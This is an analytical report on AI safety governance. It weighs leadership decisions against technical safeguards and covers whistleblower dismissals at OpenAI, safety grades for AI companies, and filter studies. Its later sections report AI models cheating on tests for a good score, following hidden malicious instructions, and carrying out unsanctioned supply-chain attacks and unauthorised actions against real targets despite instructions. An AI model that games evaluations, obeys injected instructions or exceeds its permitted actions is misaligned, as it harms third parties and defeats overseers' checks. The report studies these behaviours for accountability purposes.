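### Protection for whistleblowers

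Boards and regulators depend on employees to report problems, and OpenAI's past agreements discouraged some from reporting them. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's contracts could penalise staff who went to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had already cancelled its non-disparagement terms and that its policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

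SB 53 now forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell directors what people have reported through it. With such a channel in 2023, OpenAI's directors might have heard about the launch in India sooner. New York relies mainly on its general labour law, which protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had similar protection since August 2026.

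These laws give much less protection to someone who talks to an outside researcher, which OpenAI suspected in its most disputed dismissals. On 1 October 2026 it fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the investigation began after a September article described a design for Astra that made the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

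OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. They say they shared nothing confidential and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had supposedly mishandled. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the researchers had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Two of them had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

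Without the messages, outsiders can't tell who is right. A security team can reasonably worry about disappearing messages, and OpenAI isn't the only company that guards its designs. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic gives METR's staff wide access but tells its own employees not to discuss model architectures with them. But checking personal phones would frighten many employees who had done nothing wrong. It would help to know whether OpenAI has treated other leaks as severely when the suspects weren't critics of its safety work.

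Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that hasn't happened. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, as saying that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

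Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that the organisations are well chosen but the terms don't meet Altman's promise. The announced terms don't let an assessor stop a release, so an assessor's influence depends on what it can publish and whether executives listen.

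Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar also wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight, although OpenAI had announced six days earlier that training had resumed.

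A congressional committee can subpoena a company, but individual members who write a letter can't force it to answer. Apparently, no reply had become public by early December. OpenAI did answer an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, but didn't mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

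## What measurements across many systems and companies show

The case histories so far can't show whether bad decisions or weak safeguards cause harm more often, because most became well known only after something had gone wrong. Studies of many systems or companies can do better, but nearly all measure only one of the two causes, or measure something other than safety.

### Why engineers think AI projects fail

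In RAND's 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, 84% of the interviewees from industry named leadership as the main reason AI projects fail. People who argue that leadership matters more than technology often cite this figure. RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, all with at least five years' experience building machine learning models, according to TechSpot.

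These were projects that didn't deliver what an organisation wanted, and usually nobody gets hurt when that happens. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) describes a seat bracket that General Motors designed with AI. It was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original, but GM never produced it because the company's suppliers worked with stamped steel. A dangerous product can also be popular, as Grok's image editing was.

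RAND asked only technical staff. Engineers may see their managers' mistakes more clearly than their own, and managers might well have blamed the engineers if RAND had asked them.

The figure is the share of engineers who named leadership as the main cause of failure, but it is also easy to mistake for a share of failures. The consultants McClure and Gerdau first report it correctly but later write that "84% of failures" trace to leadership. Suppose 100 engineers have each seen ten projects fail. For 84 of them, leadership caused three of the ten failures, and no other cause accounted for more than two. For the other 16, leadership caused none. Then 84% of the engineers would name leadership as the main cause, although it caused only 252 of the 1,000 failures, or about 25%.

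The result also depends on how people sort the causes. RAND identified five: poor leadership, poor data, chasing new technology for its own sake, too little investment in infrastructure, and problems beyond what AI can currently do. McClure and Gerdau count only the last as a real technical limit, but an engineer could reasonably call bad data a technical problem too. McClure and Gerdau also cite a survey of 2,525 decision-makers, 91% of whom had faced technological, organisational and cultural problems at the same time. If that is typical, asking people to name one main cause leaves out most of what happened.

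### Counting the causes of AI incidents

A more direct approach is to collect incidents in which AI did harm and sort them by cause. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of these incidents, and *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to classify them. Experts record what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failure probably caused the harm. They often have to infer the failure, because AI developers, unlike airlines, have rarely had to publish an investigation. The scheme has no category for a manager who launched despite a warning, so it can't be used to measure how often that happens.

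The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, contains 777 descriptions of risks from 43 documents. Of these, 51% name an AI system as the cause and 34% name people. But these are risks that researchers had written about, and a topic can attract many papers without causing many accidents. "People" includes criminals and careless users as well as executives.

Even a better scheme would depend on what outsiders can find out. The first news reports usually describe what a system did, while the discussions that led to its release may stay secret for years. For example, Meta employees wrote about parental controls for chatbots in early 2024, but the public didn't see those messages until January 2026.

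Suppose 100 of 200 incidents followed an ignored warning, but only 20 of those warnings became public. A researcher would find 20 bad decisions and might attribute the other 180 incidents to technology. Researchers can also overestimate the role of bad decisions, because lawyers and journalists search hardest for warnings after the worst incidents. It is also often unclear whether the company that built a system or the one that bought it should be held responsible for it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

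### Pressure and injuries in other industries

Research on workplace injuries has better data, because many American employers must record them. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel compared these records with companies' profits. Companies that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts gave employees heavier workloads, cut discretionary spending, and had injury rates about 5 to 15% higher than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably.

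This is consistent with managers sometimes neglecting safety to reach a target. The companies that comfortably beat their forecasts didn't have the most injuries, as they should have if busy years had simply raised both profits and injuries. But the study is observational, so other differences between the companies could explain part of the gap.

In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), the psychologist Dov Zohar ran an experiment to test the effect of leadership. Some supervisors got weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety, and their own managers saw it too. These supervisors began to raise safety more often, and their workers had fewer minor injuries. Supervisors in the control groups didn't change. The control groups make this stronger evidence than a correlation, although it concerns supervisors rather than chief executives,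 and minor injuries rather than disasters.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it hadn't picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. This shows that outside pressure on managers can work, but not how much of the benefit came from technical safeguards that employers may have added in response, such as machine guards.

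These studies make it more plausible that deadlines and bosses' priorities affect the safety of AI. The effect may differ in size at AI companies, because factory hazards are mostly familiar and change slowly, while an AI company may release a new model every few weeks with dangers nobody has met before.

### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI developers on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts chose how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall scores, where an A is worth 4, and the grades in two of the areas.

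| | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If leadership matters a great deal, companies with better governance should do less harm. Converting the letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the last two columns, where 1 would be a perfect match. This supports the theory only weakly, because there are just nine companies and they differ in much besides governance. Anthropic, for example, got the best governance grade but also did well on safety benchmarks, so its better record on harm could come from its models. The same small panel also gave all the grades, so a good general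 impression of a company could have raised both.

"Current harms" also oddly combines benchmark results with privacy, military work and the handling of major incidents. The reviewers pointed out that serious harm can occur outside the tests despite good benchmark scores. OpenAI, for instance, did well on the benchmarks but lost marks over lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for deaths.

The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and couldn't check companies' claims. It admits that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside but is what one would most want to know about leaders. Some indicators measure cooperation instead, such as whether a company answered the Institute's survey (five of the nine did) and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. The Institute has its own position on such issues. In 2023 it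 published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025).

Some of the index's findings are useful even to readers who doubt its grades. OpenAI disclosed that its model was widely used inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. But the index's evidence ends on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether a broken promise leads to an accident.

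An academic audit found a similar gap between promises and practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained from developers in 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, but it was only 17% for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could credit only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, about a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so a high score does not guarantee that a company will avoid a serious accident.

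### What happens when a filter is switched on

Safeguards are easier to study than leaders, because researchers can test the same model with and without a safeguard. Anthropic did this with filters it calls "constitutional classifiers". To train them, it writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate examples of each, and trains the filters on those examples.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks on a version of Claude, with and without filters meant to block them. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

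The company's leaders stayed the same between the two tests, so the filters clearly caused the improvement. Few studies of organisations can rule out other explanations so easily. But the developer ran the tests itself, and they covered a narrow range of dangerous subjects and measured successful attacks rather than harm to people.

Determined people can be more inventive than artificial attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get past a demonstration version with eight levels. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, and four completed every level. A person who succeeds can share the method with others, so a 95% reduction in successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean 95% less harm.

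Anthropic's researchers later made the filters much cheaper to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version added only about 1% to computing costs and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. An executive has a financial reason to switch off a filter that adds almost a quarter to the cost of running a model, but almost none if it adds 1%. Engineers who reduce the cost of a safety measure may therefore make leaders more likely to keep it.

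The protection may not last, though. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems. Other testers found in December that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A filter's measured success rate therefore depends partly on how hard people have tried to get past it so far.

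Another safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute tested this on protein models whose weights anyone can download. The method removed dangerous abilities effectively with little damage to other abilities, but further training might restore the dangerous ones. A company that releases such a model can't later switch the safeguard off, as it could with a filter, but it also can't stop other people from retraining the model.

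### Differences between models

Models from different companies behave very differently on the same tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. One set of 25 scenarios measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

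The ranking changed when the testers hid malicious instructions in material a model had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following the instructions within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Google's models were therefore near the bottom on one measure and at the top on another. The quality of Google's leadership can't easily explain that difference by itself, although executives may have chosen to spend more on protecting the newer and more powerful model.

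Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. This connection is awkward because the tracker ranks an OpenAI model first. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly, so working with Gray Swan doesn't seem to guarantee a good score.

Models from one company can differ just as much. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave OpenAI's models a simulated hacking test and checked whether they attacked targets outside the test. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran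 supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still carried out these attacks occasionally after the testers stated more clearly which targets were allowed.

If the testers switched off the hacking filters for all three models, as they did for Astra, the differences must come from the models themselves, because all three faced the same situation. Astra and Sol ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test, which used security systems as bait.

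| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the bait in OpenAI's test | 0% | 56% |
| Completed an attack in the AI Security Institute's simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Both results could be correct, because the tests gave models different opportunities to misbehave, and a model might misbehave in one test but not the other. Astra could do worse than Sol in one particular situation despite its better overall record in OpenAI's evaluations. Models may also behave differently when they detect that an environment is simulated, which the AI Security Institute considers the main weakness of its own test. A leader who relied on either test alone could be badly wrong about which model was safer.

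The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the internet. These were an accident in the institute's own testing and occurred in ten of the 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and Sol took two, but whether their rates differ depends on how many runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had eight or nine times as many runs as Sol, their rates would be about the same.

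The Institute is part of a government and has no product to launch, so commercial pressure doesn't explain this accident. Someone still decided to let the agents reach the live internet, and a different decision would have kept them away from real targets. But an organisation whose purpose is safety made much the same mistake as the AI companies. This suggests replacing ambitious executives with cautious ones wouldn't be enough if nobody yet understands how these models will behave.

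### How a study could compare the two causes

None of this evidence compares leaders' decisions with safeguards directly. The best studies of safeguards keep the decision fixed, while the studies of organisations rarely measure safeguards. A study of both would have to begin with a list of deployments drawn up before anyone knew which would go wrong, including the many that turned out to be uneventful. For each one, researchers would need:

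- an independent test of its safeguards before launch
- a record of any warnings and what leaders did about them
- a count of the harm that followed and of how many people used the system.

The people judging the warnings shouldn't know what happened afterwards, or hindsight will affect their verdicts. The study would also have to include careful leaders with weak safeguards and careless leaders with strong ones. If careful leaders always have good safeguards, no amount of data can separate the effects of the two. Even then, the study couldn't assign percentages of blame, but it could estimate how much harm companies would prevent by using a better filter or by adopting a rule that one serious warning stops a launch.

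There are also too few major AI launches to measure the effect of leadership reliably. Suppose 2% of deployments under careful leaders cause serious harm, compared with 4% under careless leaders. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,140 deployments of each kind. The nine companies in the Safety Index launch far fewer major models than that. Researchers could also count near misses and minor updates, but a company that looks harder for near misses will find more of them.

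An experiment would need fewer assumptions. A company could randomly select some of its minor updates for an extra review by staff who can delay them, and separately select at random which updates get a stricter filter. Comparing the four resulting groups would show how much each measure helped alone and how much they helped together. Weakening the safeguards on a dangerous model for research would be wrong, so tests of serious risks would have to use simulated launches. These could show what managers decide, but not how much harm would follow.

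No widely cited study of AI has done all this. US government oversight may lead to better data. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator to evaluate such models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. If the auditors recorded warnings and decisions before each launch, in the same way at every company, researchers could eventually compare the launches that went wrong with those that didn't. Audits that check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework would produce little more than another set of grades.
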